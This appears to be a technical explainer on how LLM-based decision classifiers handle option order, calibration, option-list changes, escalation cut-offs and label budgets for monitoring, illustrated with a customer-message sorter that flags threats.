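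Laya's average accuracy was 41.6% on the questions where its answer changed with the option order and 78.6% on the others. Many of the questions with changing answers were in languages that Laya handles badly. Its answer changed on 89% of the Tamil questions and none of the Spanish ones, although there were only 28 questions in each language.

A company that refers low-confidence messages to a person will therefore catch many order-sensitive answers without testing for them. It can still miss order-sensitive threat alerts, because a change in option order can move the probability of a threat across the 4.8% alert threshold even when the model confidently classifies the message as a refund request.

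### Eight remedies compared

Liu and colleagues tested eight ways to reduce order sensitivity on the same baseline, a decision model they trained from Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 891,107 examples. The figures below are averages over MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MASSIVE, the three datasets with no examples in the training data. Some methods have several versions and so take up more than one row.

| Method | Average accuracy | Right in all orders | Flip rate | Model runs per question |
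|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.5% | 47.1% | 17.7% | 1 |
| Dividing out a position prior | 59.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 1 to 4 |
| One temperature per position | 59.6% | 47.1% | 17.7% | 1 |
| Shuffled training, 2 passes | 58.7% | 46.9% | 16.7% | 1 |
| Shuffled training, 4 passes | 57.1% | 45.1% | 16.1% | 1 |
| Fixed-order training, 4 passes | 56.9% | 40.1% | 23.4% | 1 |
| Average over 8 random orders | 60.5% | 56.1% | 6.8% | 8 |
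| Average over all rotations | 60.5% | 55.5% | 7.0% | one per option |
| Shortlist, then average | 60.3% | 60.3% | 0% | one per shortlisted option, plus one |
| Options encoded separately | 48.8% | 48.8% | 0% | one per option, plus one |
| Tree attention, no retraining | 58.6% | 58.6% | 0% | 1 |
| Tree attention, trained | 59.0% | 59.0% | 0% | 1 |

(Fixed-order training is a control for the effect of the extra passes.)

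### Dividing out a position prior

A position prior is the average preference of a model for each place in the list. The method that Liu and colleagues tested, called PriDe, estimates it from unlabelled questions:

1. Take a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and run each one in K orders so that every option takes every position.
2. For each question, average the log-probabilities that the model gives to position 1 over all K orders, then do the same for the other positions. Every option has stood in every position, so differences between the options cancel out.
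3. Turn these averages into probabilities and average them over the sample. The result is the prior.
4. For every other question, divide the probability at each position by the prior for that position, then rescale the results to sum to 1.

In the example with the bonus of 0.5, the prior is 35.5% for the first position and 21.5% for each of the others. Dividing by this prior removes the bonus exactly.

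The method failed on real questions, where accuracy under all orders fell from 47.1% to 45.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that most of the sensitivity comes from how a particular question interacts with the order of its options, which no prior shared by all questions can correct. The small datasets also hurt accuracy, since 5% of the 200 MASSIVE questions is only 10, too few to estimate a prior over 60 positions. Using a separate temperature for each position had almost no effect, probably because it also applies the same correction to every question.

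The label prior that Zhang and colleagues use is riskier, because it also reflects how common each option is. On a test set of 46,320 decisions, dividing out this prior lowered the accuracy of two Qwen models by 3.0 and 2.0 points.

### Shuffling the options in training

A developer can shuffle the options each time an example comes up in training and reorder the target probabilities to match. Position then carries no information about the right answer, so relying on it doesn't improve the model's predictions.

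The table shows that shuffling the options has a modest benefit, which overfitting partly hides. With four passes over the data, the flip rate was 16.1% with shuffling and 23.4% without it. The baseline, trained for only one pass, had a flip rate of 17.7%, so repeating the examples increased order sensitivity by itself. The extra passes also lowered average accuracy on the three new datasets. It may be best to shuffle the options without adding passes, although Liu and colleagues' baseline, which saw each example once in a single random order, was still far from stable.

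Teke tested shuffling on a version of the Turkish decision model that reads the options one after another. This version was about as accurate as the released one, which scores each option without seeing the others, but 2.3% to 2.8% of its answers still changed with the order of the options.

Shuffling may also leave a bias towards certain positions. When Khan and Logesh L repeated the test with 12 identical options, the version of Laya trained on shuffled options gave the most likely position 2.2 times the probability of the least likely. The ratio was only 1.4 for the version trained in a fixed order, so shuffling didn't reduce this bias, even though it made the answers to real questions more stable.

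### Averaging over orders

The developer runs the message with the options in several orders, matches the probabilities by option and averages them. This always gives a better Brier score than the average of the separate orders' scores, and the improvement has an exact formula.

Let pₛₖ be the probability of option k in order s, p̄ₖ its mean over m orders, and yₖ 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The error in one order splits into two parts:

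pₛₖ − yₖ = (p̄ₖ − yₖ) + (pₛₖ − p̄ₖ)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The product disappears when we average over the orders, because the deviations pₛₖ − p̄ₖ add up to zero. Summing over the options leaves

average Brier score = Brier score of the mean + Σₖ (1/m) Σₛ (pₛₖ − p̄ₖ)²

The last term is the variance between orders. Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one order, and 0.5 and 0.5 in the other. If the first option is correct, the Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, and their average is 0.26. The mean probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, which give a Brier score of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Each option's probability is 0.2 away from its mean in both orders, so the variance summed over the two options is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which is the difference between 0.26 and 0.18.

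The variance term doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a developer can calculate the improvement from unlabelled messages. The mean can still score worse than the best single order. In this example the first order alone scores better, at 0.02, but nobody could have known that before seeing the answer.

Zhang and colleagues average the log-probabilities instead, then apply softmax. This removes the effect of position exactly if each logit is the sum of a part that depends on the option and a part that depends on its position. Over a full set of rotations, each option appears once in every position, so the position parts add the same amount to every option's average and cancel in the softmax. For message A, this method recovers the probabilities without the bonus, including 52.3% for refund, while the plain mean gives 51.9%.

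Averaging the log-probabilities over the orders and exponentiating the results gives values that add up to a number Z, which is at most 1. After these values are rescaled to add up to 1, the log loss is lower than the average log loss over the orders by exactly −ln Z. In the example with two options, the method gives 0.75 and 0.25, and Z is 0.894. If the first option is correct, the log loss is 0.288, compared with an average of 0.399 over the orders.

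Zhang and colleagues tested this averaging on eleven general language models with 20 options. The share of answers that changed when they reversed the list fell from 33% to 14% on banking questions and from 33% to 18% on newsgroup posts, while accuracy rose by 7.2 and 5.9 points. The remaining changes show that position effects in real models aren't simply additive. Rotating a list keeps most options next to the same neighbours, so it can't remove effects that depend on those neighbours. For the same reason, eight random orders did slightly better than all ten rotations when Liu and colleagues tested them on MMLU-Pro.

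Averaging over option orders improved Laya's accuracy only slightly, because most of its errors were the same in every order. A confidence-weighted vote over about four orders was right on 69.7% of the questions, compared with 69.1% for a single order.

### Reducing the cost of averaging

With 151 options, a full set of rotations takes 151 model runs. In Liu and colleagues' speed test, this raised the median response time from 41 milliseconds to almost 5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of runs by stopping once the two highest options are far enough apart in average log-probability. On a task with 18 options, one model needed 10.6 rotations on average. In a check on separate data, the share of its answers that differed from those given by averaging all rotations was below 0.8%, with 95% confidence. The method met its 1% target for this share in only two of the four cases tested.

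The shortlist method first asks a yes/no question about each option separately. It keeps the highest-scoring options until their combined share reaches 99%, with a minimum of three, and averages the predictions over the rotations of that shortlist. The starting order doesn't affect the result, so the flip rate is zero. But the shortlist can be long, and on CLINC150 the method needed an average of 98 runs per question.

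### Averaged probabilities still need recalibration

Averaging a model's probabilities over option orders can make them underconfident. Suppose the answer to half of a set of yes/no questions is yes, and the model gives "yes" a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2 in each of two orders. Its probabilities are calibrated in both orders, and its mistakes in one are unrelated to its mistakes in the other. When both orders give 0.8, the mean is 0.8, but the true probability of yes is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94, because two independent pieces of evidence agree.

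In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes in every order, so averaging over orders has a smaller effect, though in the same direction. The averaged prediction's top probability can't exceed the average of the top probabilities from the separate orders, while accuracy usually stays the same or rises a little. This improves calibration if the model is overconfident and worsens it if the model is underconfident.

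Using the label prior and averaging over option orders often doesn't improve calibration enough. On newsgroup posts, the eleven models had a calibration error of 0.285 with both methods, slightly above the 0.276 they started with. A fitted temperature reduced the error to 0.099. The developer should fit that temperature on the averaged probabilities, because the best temperature for a single order will usually be different.

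### Hiding the options from one another

A model's predictions can't depend on option order if it processes each option without seeing the others or their positions. One way to do this is to encode the message and each option separately and compare the resulting vectors. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this lowered average accuracy by 10.7 points on the three new datasets. An option's vector can't reflect details of the question, which lowers accuracy most when those details reverse the question's meaning. On questions with a negation, such as "which is NOT...", accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the baseline.

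Tree attention keeps the link between question and option. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model uses other parts of the text when it processes a word, and a mask can block some of those connections:

1. The model processes the message and the question once.
2. It processes each option as a separate branch. The words of an option can draw on the message, the question and earlier words of the same option, but not on other options.
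3. Every branch starts at the same position number, so the model can't tell which option came first.
4. A final token draws on the message and all the branches. The model compares its vector with the vector at the end of each branch to get one logit per option, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

This takes a single model run. Over all seven datasets, the trained version had the same average accuracy as the baseline, 67.9%, and its answers never changed when the options were reordered. On CLINC150, its median response time was 44 milliseconds, against 41 for the baseline. Each training step took 20% longer. The parallel layout that Khan and Logesh L used for Laya works similarly and reduced the flip rate to 0.5%.

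Using the mask on a model that hasn't trained with it is risky. Liu and colleagues added it to their finished baseline and lost only 1.1 points over the seven datasets. But when Zhang and colleagues tried it on the general model Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on an 18-option task fell to 4.2%, about the same as guessing. Averaging over rotations gave 63.3%. The difference may come from how the two models answer. The baseline had learned to score each option at its own marker, while Qwen2.5-7B had to compare the options and name a letter.

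Some options, such as "none of these", make sense only in relation to the others. *LightDecision-1* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) processes the options in separate branches, then lets the finished option vectors exchange information through layers that ignore order. In its 4-billion-parameter model, blocking this exchange lowered accuracy on questions about infographics from 92.2% to 91.4%, and progress in computer games from 31.2% to 29.9%. These differences are small and reported without uncertainty intervals, so the evidence that these tasks require the exchange is weak.

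### A stable model can still be miscalibrated

A model can give the same probabilities in every option order and still be miscalibrated. Teke's released model never changes its answer when the options are reordered, but its smooth calibration error was 0.158 on questions about attacks on AI systems, compared with 0.025 to 0.084 on other subjects.

Probabilities can also shift when the flip rate is low. Shen and colleagues measured answer changes and probability shifts on 48 infographic questions, comparing the original option order with three rotations. WeMM-JEV-27B changed only one of 144 answers, but the probability of one option moved by 0.26. Intern-Decision-4B changed 22 answers, and its largest probability shift was 0.63. The two LightDecision-1 models changed no answers, and their probabilities moved by less than one part in a million.

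Even this measurement doesn't show whether a model is calibrated in each order. Liu and colleagues and Khan and Logesh L focus on accuracy and flips, and Zhang and colleagues report calibration error before and after averaging. None of them report a Brier score or calibration error for each order among their main results. Shen and colleagues publish reliability diagrams but don't separate them by order. This is enough for their own models, whose probabilities don't change with option order, but not for the order-sensitive models used for comparison.

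Errors can cancel between option orders, as they do between groups of questions, so a model that looks calibrated in a test with mixed orders may be overconfident in the one order that a company always uses.

### When order matters little

Strong models are fairly stable when there are few options and the question is clear. Piccolo and colleagues classified posts into four emotions using four versions of the question, which put each emotion in each position once. The standard deviation of macro-F1 over the four versions was 0.8 points for Jev, 0.9 for OpenAI Decisions, 1.3 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.3 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B. The wording changed along with the order, so the study can't show which of the two affected Qwen.

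Average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change, because a change from right to wrong on one post can offset the opposite change on another. But Liu and colleagues' results suggest that Jev's individual answers rarely change either, with flip rates of 0.6% and 2.1% on the two datasets with four options. Difficulty seems to matter as well as the number of options, since OpenAI Decisions had a flip rate of 2.7% on the easier four-option dataset and 10.0% on the harder one. Zhang and colleagues found no measurable gain in accuracy from averaging over option orders on 1,704 decisions with two to six options. Teke reports that the order sensitivity of other models on a Turkish benchmark ranged from 0.039 for Jev to 0.590 for Laya.

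The company with the message sorter can also list its four options in the same order every time. This makes the results consistent but doesn't remove the bias. If threat of harm always comes last, its probability may always be too low. In a fixed order, a bonus for a position has the same effect as adding a constant to one option's logit. Vector scaling, or Platt scaling on the threat probabilities, can correct that constant if there are enough labelled threats. Neither method can correct effects that differ from message to message, which may be the larger part of the bias.

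To check whether a fixed order is good enough, the company can run a few thousand unlabelled messages in all four rotations and count how often the rotations put the probability of a threat on different sides of 4.8%. If this almost never happens, one order is enough. If it happens often, the company can average the four rotations, which takes four model runs per message. Compared with using a random rotation, averaging lowers the expected Brier score by the variance across rotations, measured on those same messages.

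## Keeping probabilities valid when data or options change

A classifier can lose its calibration even when no one retrains it, for example because threats become more common, customers write about new things, or someone edits the list of options. A simple formula can correct for some of these changes, but others require new labels or a new model.

### When an option becomes more or less common

Suppose a developer trained a threat detector on messages of which half were threats, but only 5% of the messages it now receives are. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a message with text x belongs to option k is

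P(k | x) = P(x | k) × πₖ / P(x)

Here πₖ is the overall frequency of option k, and P(x | k) is how often messages of that kind have this text. If only the frequencies change, from πₖ to πₖ′, then P(x | k) stays the same. The developer can therefore multiply each old probability pₖ by πₖ′/πₖ and rescale the results to add up to 1:

pₖ′ = pₖ(πₖ′/πₖ) / Σⱼ pⱼ(πⱼ′/πⱼ)

For a message with a stated threat probability of 0.80, the two products are 0.80 × 0.05/0.50 = 0.08 for a threat and 0.20 × 0.95/0.50 = 0.38 for no threat. The corrected probability is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.38), or about 0.17.

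That is still above the company's threshold of 0.048, but many other messages fall below it. A stated probability of about 0.49 becomes 0.048 after correction. Without the correction, the company would escalate messages whose true probability of being a threat is as low as 0.003.

*VX-One* (Santillana, 2026) proves that a single temperature can't make this correction in general, because each option needs its own factor. On a yes/no question, the correction adds a constant to the logit, so Platt scaling fitted on recent labels already includes it.

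The formula works only if the probabilities were calibrated at the old frequencies and each kind of message still looks the same as before. Suppose an organised campaign raises threats from 1% to 5% of messages, and the classifier gives the campaign's wording a threat probability of 0.001. The correction multiplies the odds of a threat by about 5.2 for every message. This raises the probability for the campaign's messages to only 0.005, so the company still misses them. It also raises the probability for ordinary messages at 0.01 to 0.05, and the company starts escalating them needlessly.

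The developer also has to know the new frequencies. If 20 of 400 randomly chosen messages are threats, the true share is probably between 3% and 7%, which puts the corrected probability in the example between 0.11 and 0.23. Some methods estimate the frequencies without labels, under the same assumptions as the formula. They correct the probabilities using a first guess at the frequencies, average the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeat until the estimate barely changes.

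### When the messages themselves change

Santillana's study of VX-One shows how badly calibration can fail when the inputs change. VX-One is a small model that classifies network connections as attacks or harmless traffic. It has between about 100,000 and 6 million parameters and takes traffic statistics as input, so it isn't a language model.

The rise in ECE from 0.04 to 0.40 reported in the abstract compares different datasets. For methods trained on labelled attacks, ECE was at most 0.066 on UNSW-NB15, and 0.39 to 0.45 on CIC-IDS2017 when the test traffic came from a later day than the training traffic. The difference within CIC-IDS2017 is larger, because ECE was at most 0.001 when training and test connections came from a random split of the same days.

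The later day contained two waves of attacks. The first flooded a server with requests, and the second scanned computers for open ports. The training data contained no port scans, and a single connection from a scan looks much like ordinary traffic.

In Santillana's tests, a correction fitted on earlier data lowered the Brier score from 0.125 to 0.056 during the first wave. During the second, even a correction fitted on labels from the first wave lowered it only from 0.539 to 0.504. Attacks made up 55.5% of the connections in the second wave, so always predicting a 55.5% chance of attack would have scored 0.247. Methods for estimating frequencies without labels gave a share of attacks of 4% or less.

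Further training on the first wave helped the model rank the port scans. Its AUROC, the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless connection, rose from 0.56 to 0.84 after two passes, then fell to 0.76 after four. But the training didn't improve Santillana's measure of the gap between predicted and actual attacks, so a company can't rely on last month's labels to calibrate a classifier for a kind of message that first appeared today.

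Low confidence doesn't reliably reveal new kinds of input either. Santillana left one family of attacks out of training at a time and then tested the model on it. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, an average of 97% of the unfamiliar attacks fell below a confidence cut-off of 0.99, so the model withheld its predictions for them. On CIC-IDS2017, only 18% did, and the model classified most of the unfamiliar attacks as harmless with near certainty.

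Other changes harm calibration less. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested credit-risk models on data from a different period. The models' ECE was 0.071 to 0.081 before recalibration and 0.005 to 0.029 after. Khan and Misri fitted a correction for Laya on clean text, and it kept 63% of its benefit under the worst text distortion they tried.

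Missing information is another common change. When Nandakishore removed the message thread from customer-service cases, the accuracy of the fine-tuned Laya fell from 80% to 33%, but its average confidence fell by only 11 points. A confidence cut-off chosen on complete cases would therefore no longer be valid.

### What should happen when the option list changes

The correct change in the probabilities depends on what happens to the messages. Here are three changes to output B from the escalation example.

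| Option | Before | "Job enquiry" added | Account access removed | Refund split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.526 | 0.30 + 0.20 |
| Technical fault | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.263 | 0.25 |
| Threat of harm | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.211 | 0.20 |
| Account access | 0.05 | 0.045 | – | 0.05 |
| Job enquiry | – | 0.10 | – | – |

The second column applies if job enquiries previously had no suitable option. The new option takes 10%, and the others shrink in proportion, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same (a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives). The third column applies if messages about account access no longer arrive. If they still arrive but now go to the technical team, technical fault should get all of their 0.05.

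When an option is split, the probabilities of its parts should add up to its old probability, and the other options' probabilities shouldn't change. The same applies when a new option takes all its messages from an existing one, as "cancel my contract" might take them from "refund". Renaming an option without changing its meaning shouldn't change any probabilities.

These rules concern consistency between answers. A program that always assigns each of three options a probability of one third can satisfy many of them and still be badly calibrated. A model can also have a low ECE on every list of options while its answers to individual messages change inconsistently from one list to another.

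### Adding and splitting options

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) registered their hypotheses and decision rules, then tested Jev with 299,463 requests in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* The texts were bank customers' questions, requests to a voice assistant and news stories. For each text, they first offered Jev only the right option and the strongest wrong one, then added a third option and measured the change in the log-odds between the first two.

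Every kind of added option changed the odds between the original options. Each request was run in several orders, and the random variation between identical requests was subtracted. On texts where both original options had a real chance, the typical remaining shift in log-odds was 0.20 to 0.52 on the two main datasets. A shift of 0.20 turns even odds into 55:45, and 0.52 turns them into 63:37. Adding a news topic to banking questions shifted the odds even though the topic took at most 0.1% of the probability.

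Adding one option hardly affected accuracy or ECE, so this is mainly evidence of inconsistency. The inconsistency still matters to the company, because editing an unrelated option can move a message across the threat threshold.

In their near-duplicate test, which is close to splitting an option, adding a paraphrase of the wrong option lowered the right option's average probability only from 0.656 to 0.640. Most of the paraphrase's probability came from the original wording, as it should.

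A model that scores each option separately and then rescales the scores does worse on this test. When an option is added, the ratios between the existing options stay the same, which is wrong if the new option duplicates an old one. If output B came from such a model and the developer listed refund twice under equivalent names, the total for refund would rise from 50% to 67%, and threat of harm would fall from 20% to 13%. Kev-4B, which works this way, behaved nearly like this in the study. Hiding the options from one another removes the effect of their order but can cause duplicates to be counted twice.

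Rajput and colleagues also tried asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each option. Adding options then had almost no effect on the scores, but choosing the option with the highest score was 8.7 points less accurate than asking a single multiple-choice question.

### Longer lists

Jev's odds shifted more as the list of options grew. With 255 options, mostly from unrelated subjects, the typical shift was about 1.0, and accuracy was 81.4%, down from 85.3% with two options.

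In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan and colleagues looked for a rule that predicts how accuracy falls as the number of options K grows. They gave Laya nested lists, in which each longer list contained all the options of the shorter ones. In most of their tests, accuracy a followed

ln(a / (1 − a)) = b − c × ln(K − 1)

with c between 0.68 and 0.88. At K = 2 the last term is zero, so b is the log-odds of being right with two options. A model that is right 95% of the time with two options would, with c = 0.8, be right about 74% of the time with 12.

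The rule, fitted on lists of up to six options, predicted accuracy for 7 to 12 options to within 0.6 points on average. Its predictions were off by 5 to 11 points on longer lists drawn from a mixture of 35 options. A language model again wrote and labelled the texts, so c may differ for real messages.

The odds between the right option and a fixed rival also changed with K, so Laya is inconsistent in the same sense as Jev. Besides the overconfidence with 12 options described earlier, the paper reports a test of prediction sets, which are groups of options chosen to include the right one a stated share of the time. Sets designed to include the right option 90% of the time on support topics did so only 84% of the time when the fine-tuned Laya sorted requests to a personnel department. The options and the texts both changed, so the test doesn't show which change caused the shortfall.

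Rafe and Das (2026) found in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* that the number of options directly affects calibration. Kev-9B divides its logits by a stored temperature of 2.30, fitted on questions with few options. On requests with 150 possible intents, its ECE was 0.377 with this temperature and 0.051 without it. Jev had an ECE of 0.032 on the same requests.

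Long lists of options can also exceed a model's input limit. The English version of Laya was right on 85% of requests with 20 options but only 2% with 50. With 50, its software had cut all the descriptions to save space, leaving neutral codes such as "o17". Before lengthening a list, a developer should check what text the model receives.

### Renaming options and rephrasing questions

An option's name and its written definition normally point to the same answer. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) separates the two. According to Khan and colleagues, it found that the models' probabilities follow the names more than the definitions.

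Rafe and Das tested an extreme case by swapping the names "yes" and "no" while leaving the definitions in place. The swap changed Jev's answers to 50.5% of the yes/no questions about business workflows, compared with 1.3% when they repeated identical requests. Jev's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.31, so it ranked most cases the wrong way round. This is a failure of accuracy, but probabilities that rank cases backwards can't be well calibrated either. Neutral names changed at most 2.8% of the answers. Swapping the names changed only 4% to 7% of the answers from four open models, including Kev-9B. Developers using Jev should test the classifier again whenever they change an option's name.

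Probabilities can also be inconsistent across equivalent forms of a question. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Jev 160 texts with three possible labels each and asked whether each label applied, whether it did not apply, and which of the three was right. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, about five times the error expected from random variation alone.

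When Li and colleagues asked Jev about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Exactly one label is correct, so the average probability should be 1/3, but it was 0.38. This reveals a calibration error even if we don't know which label is correct. The negation test alone can't show which of the two answers is wrong, or whether both are.

The yes/no and choice questions gave probabilities for the same label that differed by 0.09 on average. The company should therefore fit any correction on the question form it uses, and shouldn't reuse a cut-off tuned on one form for another. In the negation test, the inconsistencies were smaller for statements that Jev gave a probability of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. They averaged 0.018, which is still large compared with a threshold of 0.048.

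### Errors and the share answered

A company that escalates uncertain cases has to balance how many it answers automatically against how many of those answers are wrong. To see the trade-off, a developer sorts labelled cases by confidence and calculates the error rate among the most confident 25%, 50% and so on. These are Nandakishore's results for the fine-tuned Laya:

| Share answered automatically | 100% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
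|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among them | 23.6% | 20.0% | 16.1% | 9.2% | 2.4% |

The curve depends only on the order of the cases, so a correction that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. If the curve is flat, confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and escalating the least confident cases does no better than escalating at random.

Finding a cut-off that will give a chosen error rate on future cases is harder. Nandakishore's *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* tested this with hypotheses registered in September 2026, before any fitting. One was that a recalibration method chosen by a fixed rule would improve both log loss and ECE on new cases. Another was that a cut-off chosen on one half of the cases would keep wrong answers to 10% on the other half and beat random escalation.

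The data were 400 synthetic cases about AI agents' work, customer service, invoices and security incidents. Each case had five questions, and a language model provided the reference answers. Nandakishore used 200 cases to fit the corrections and the cut-off, and the other 200 for the final test.

Before recalibration, this version of Laya was right 77% of the time, but its average confidence was 55%. The temperatures stored with the model lowered its confidence when it should have been raised.

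| Correction | Log loss, fitting half | Log loss, test half | ECE, test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored temperatures | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.204 |
| One new temperature | 0.520 | 0.536 | 0.037 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.446 | 0.774 | 0.051 |

The fixed rule was to choose the method with the lowest log loss on the fitting half. That method was isotonic regression, which had the worst log loss on the test half, so the first hypothesis failed. Scaling with a single temperature would have worked well.

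The cut-off also missed its error target. At a cut-off of 0.70, 9.2% of the automatic answers were wrong on the fitting half, but 14.0% were wrong on the test half, where Laya answered 67% of the questions. Escalating questions at random would have left about 24% wrong, so confidence was still useful for deciding which ones to escalate. When Nandakishore trained a new copy of the model and repeated the procedure, the rule again selected isotonic regression and the error rate again missed the target, this time narrowly, at 10.3%.

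The main cause was fitting the correction and the cut-off on the same cases, which made the error rate look too low. In a later analysis, Nandakishore chose the smallest cut-off that kept the 95% upper bound on the error rate below 10%. This gave a cut-off of 0.80, with 53% of the questions answered and 10.1% of the answers wrong.

At the original cut-off, 26 of the 177 automatic answers about security incidents were wrong, including one with a confidence of 1.0. In a small additional test that involved checking 120 claims against documents, no cut-off reached the 10% target.

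### The cost of a guaranteed error rate

Rafe and Das compared three ways of setting a cut-off for an error rate of at most 5%. These are the results for Jev on 600 requests with 150 possible intents:

| How they chose the cut-off | Share answered | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| On the test requests themselves | 93% | at most 5% |
| On separate requests | 93% | 4.9% |
| With a guarantee at 90% confidence | 52.8% | 0.9% |

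The second method met the target in this test, but the upper bound on its error rate was 6.6%. To get the guarantee, Rafe and Das fixed 50 possible cut-offs in advance and tested whether the calibration data ruled out an error rate above 5% at each one. Because they were running 50 tests, they required stronger evidence in each. They then used the lowest cut-off that passed.

Much of the drop in the number of questions answered comes from this standard of proof. With 50 tests and 90% confidence overall, each test has to reach a significance level of 0.1/50 = 0.002. Even a cut-off with no wrong answers needs 122 accepted calibration cases to pass, because 0.95¹²² is just below 0.002. More calibration cases or fewer possible cut-offs would help, but any method can achieve less on a harder task. Under the guaranteed rule, Jev could answer only 8.3% of the workflow questions that Nandakishore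 used.

The guarantee applies only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) tested such a cut-off on a system that translates instructions into formal logic. Applying it to instructions of a different complexity raised the error rate in all six combinations tested.

Requests that fit none of the options are a particular risk. At the cut-off chosen on separate data, Jev answered 31% of the 200 requests that had no correct intent and should have been turned away. Adding an "out of scope" option reduced this to 19.5%, and Jev still answered 92.5% of the ordinary requests. This supports including such an option, although it does not remove the risk.

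### A monitoring routine

The company needs to label new messages regularly to check whether the classifier's probabilities are still calibrated. Staff already read the escalated messages, but labeling only those leaves the messages that the classifier handled alone unchecked. If the classifier starts giving a new kind of threat a probability of 0.001, no one will see those messages unless the company also checks cases with probabilities near 0 or 1.

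1. Save the full probability vector for every message, along with the versions of the model, the correction and the option list. With a hosted service, request a fixed model version if possible.
2. Track the share of messages escalated and the average probability of each option every day. This needs no labels and catches some sudden changes.
3. Each week or month, have people label a random sample of all messages without seeing the classifier's answer.
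4. Calculate the Brier score and its three parts, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and separate figures for threats and for each important group.
5. Before any change to the model, options or question wording, run the saved test messages through the new version and compare the results.

The parts of the Brier score help to identify the cause of a problem.

| Change | Likely cause | Response |
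|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty changes | The options have become more or less common | Estimate the new frequencies and apply the correction |
| Reliability term rises, resolution holds | The probabilities are off, but the classifier still separates the cases | Refit the recalibration on recent labels |
| Resolution falls | The classifier separates the cases less well | Collect new labels and retrain |

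More than one of these can happen at once. The parts are also noisy in small samples, so the company should compare the reliability term with the chance floor before acting on it.

The company should decide what triggers a refit before it sees the results. For example, it could refit if accuracy is significantly below average confidence in two consecutive samples. It should keep the old correction if the new one is no better on separate labels.

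### How many labels to collect

Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 90% and has been right 90% of the time. To notice that its accuracy has fallen from a₀ to a₁, the company needs about

n = ((1.645 × √(a₀(1 − a₀)) + 0.842 × √(a₁(1 − a₁))) / (a₀ − a₁))²

randomly chosen labels. This gives an 80% chance of noticing the drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labels needed per check |
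|---|---|
| 80% | 70 |
| 85% | 250 |
| 88% | 1,470 |

If average confidence stays at 90%, the same sample sizes apply to detecting overconfidence of 10, 5 or 2 points. These sizes are correct only if the earlier accuracy is known exactly, so a company that measured it on a small test set needs a larger sample.

A weekly check with a 5% chance of a false alarm would give two or three a year. Lowering that chance to 1% means replacing the critical value 1.645 with 2.326, and detecting a fall from 90% to 85% then takes about 400 labels.

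The number of labels needed to detect a rise in the Brier score depends on how much the score varies between messages. With the standard deviation of 0.28 from the earlier 100-question example, detecting a rise in the average score from 0.165 to 0.215 would take about 200 labels, and detecting a rise to 0.185 would take about 1,240.

Threats need a separate calculation. Suppose 0.2% of the messages that the company doesn't escalate are normally threats, and it wants to notice a rise to 1%. It could label 550 of these messages and investigate if at least four are threats. This has about an 80% chance of detecting the rise and a 3% chance of a false alarm.

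The company can use its labels more efficiently by labelling a larger share of the messages close to the threshold. For example, it could label 1 in 10 messages with a threat probability between 0.01 and 0.048, and 1 in 200 of those below 0.01. When it estimates the overall share of missed threats, each labelled message in the first group should count 10 times and each in the second 200 times. The second group still needs enough labels, because a new kind of threat may appear only there.
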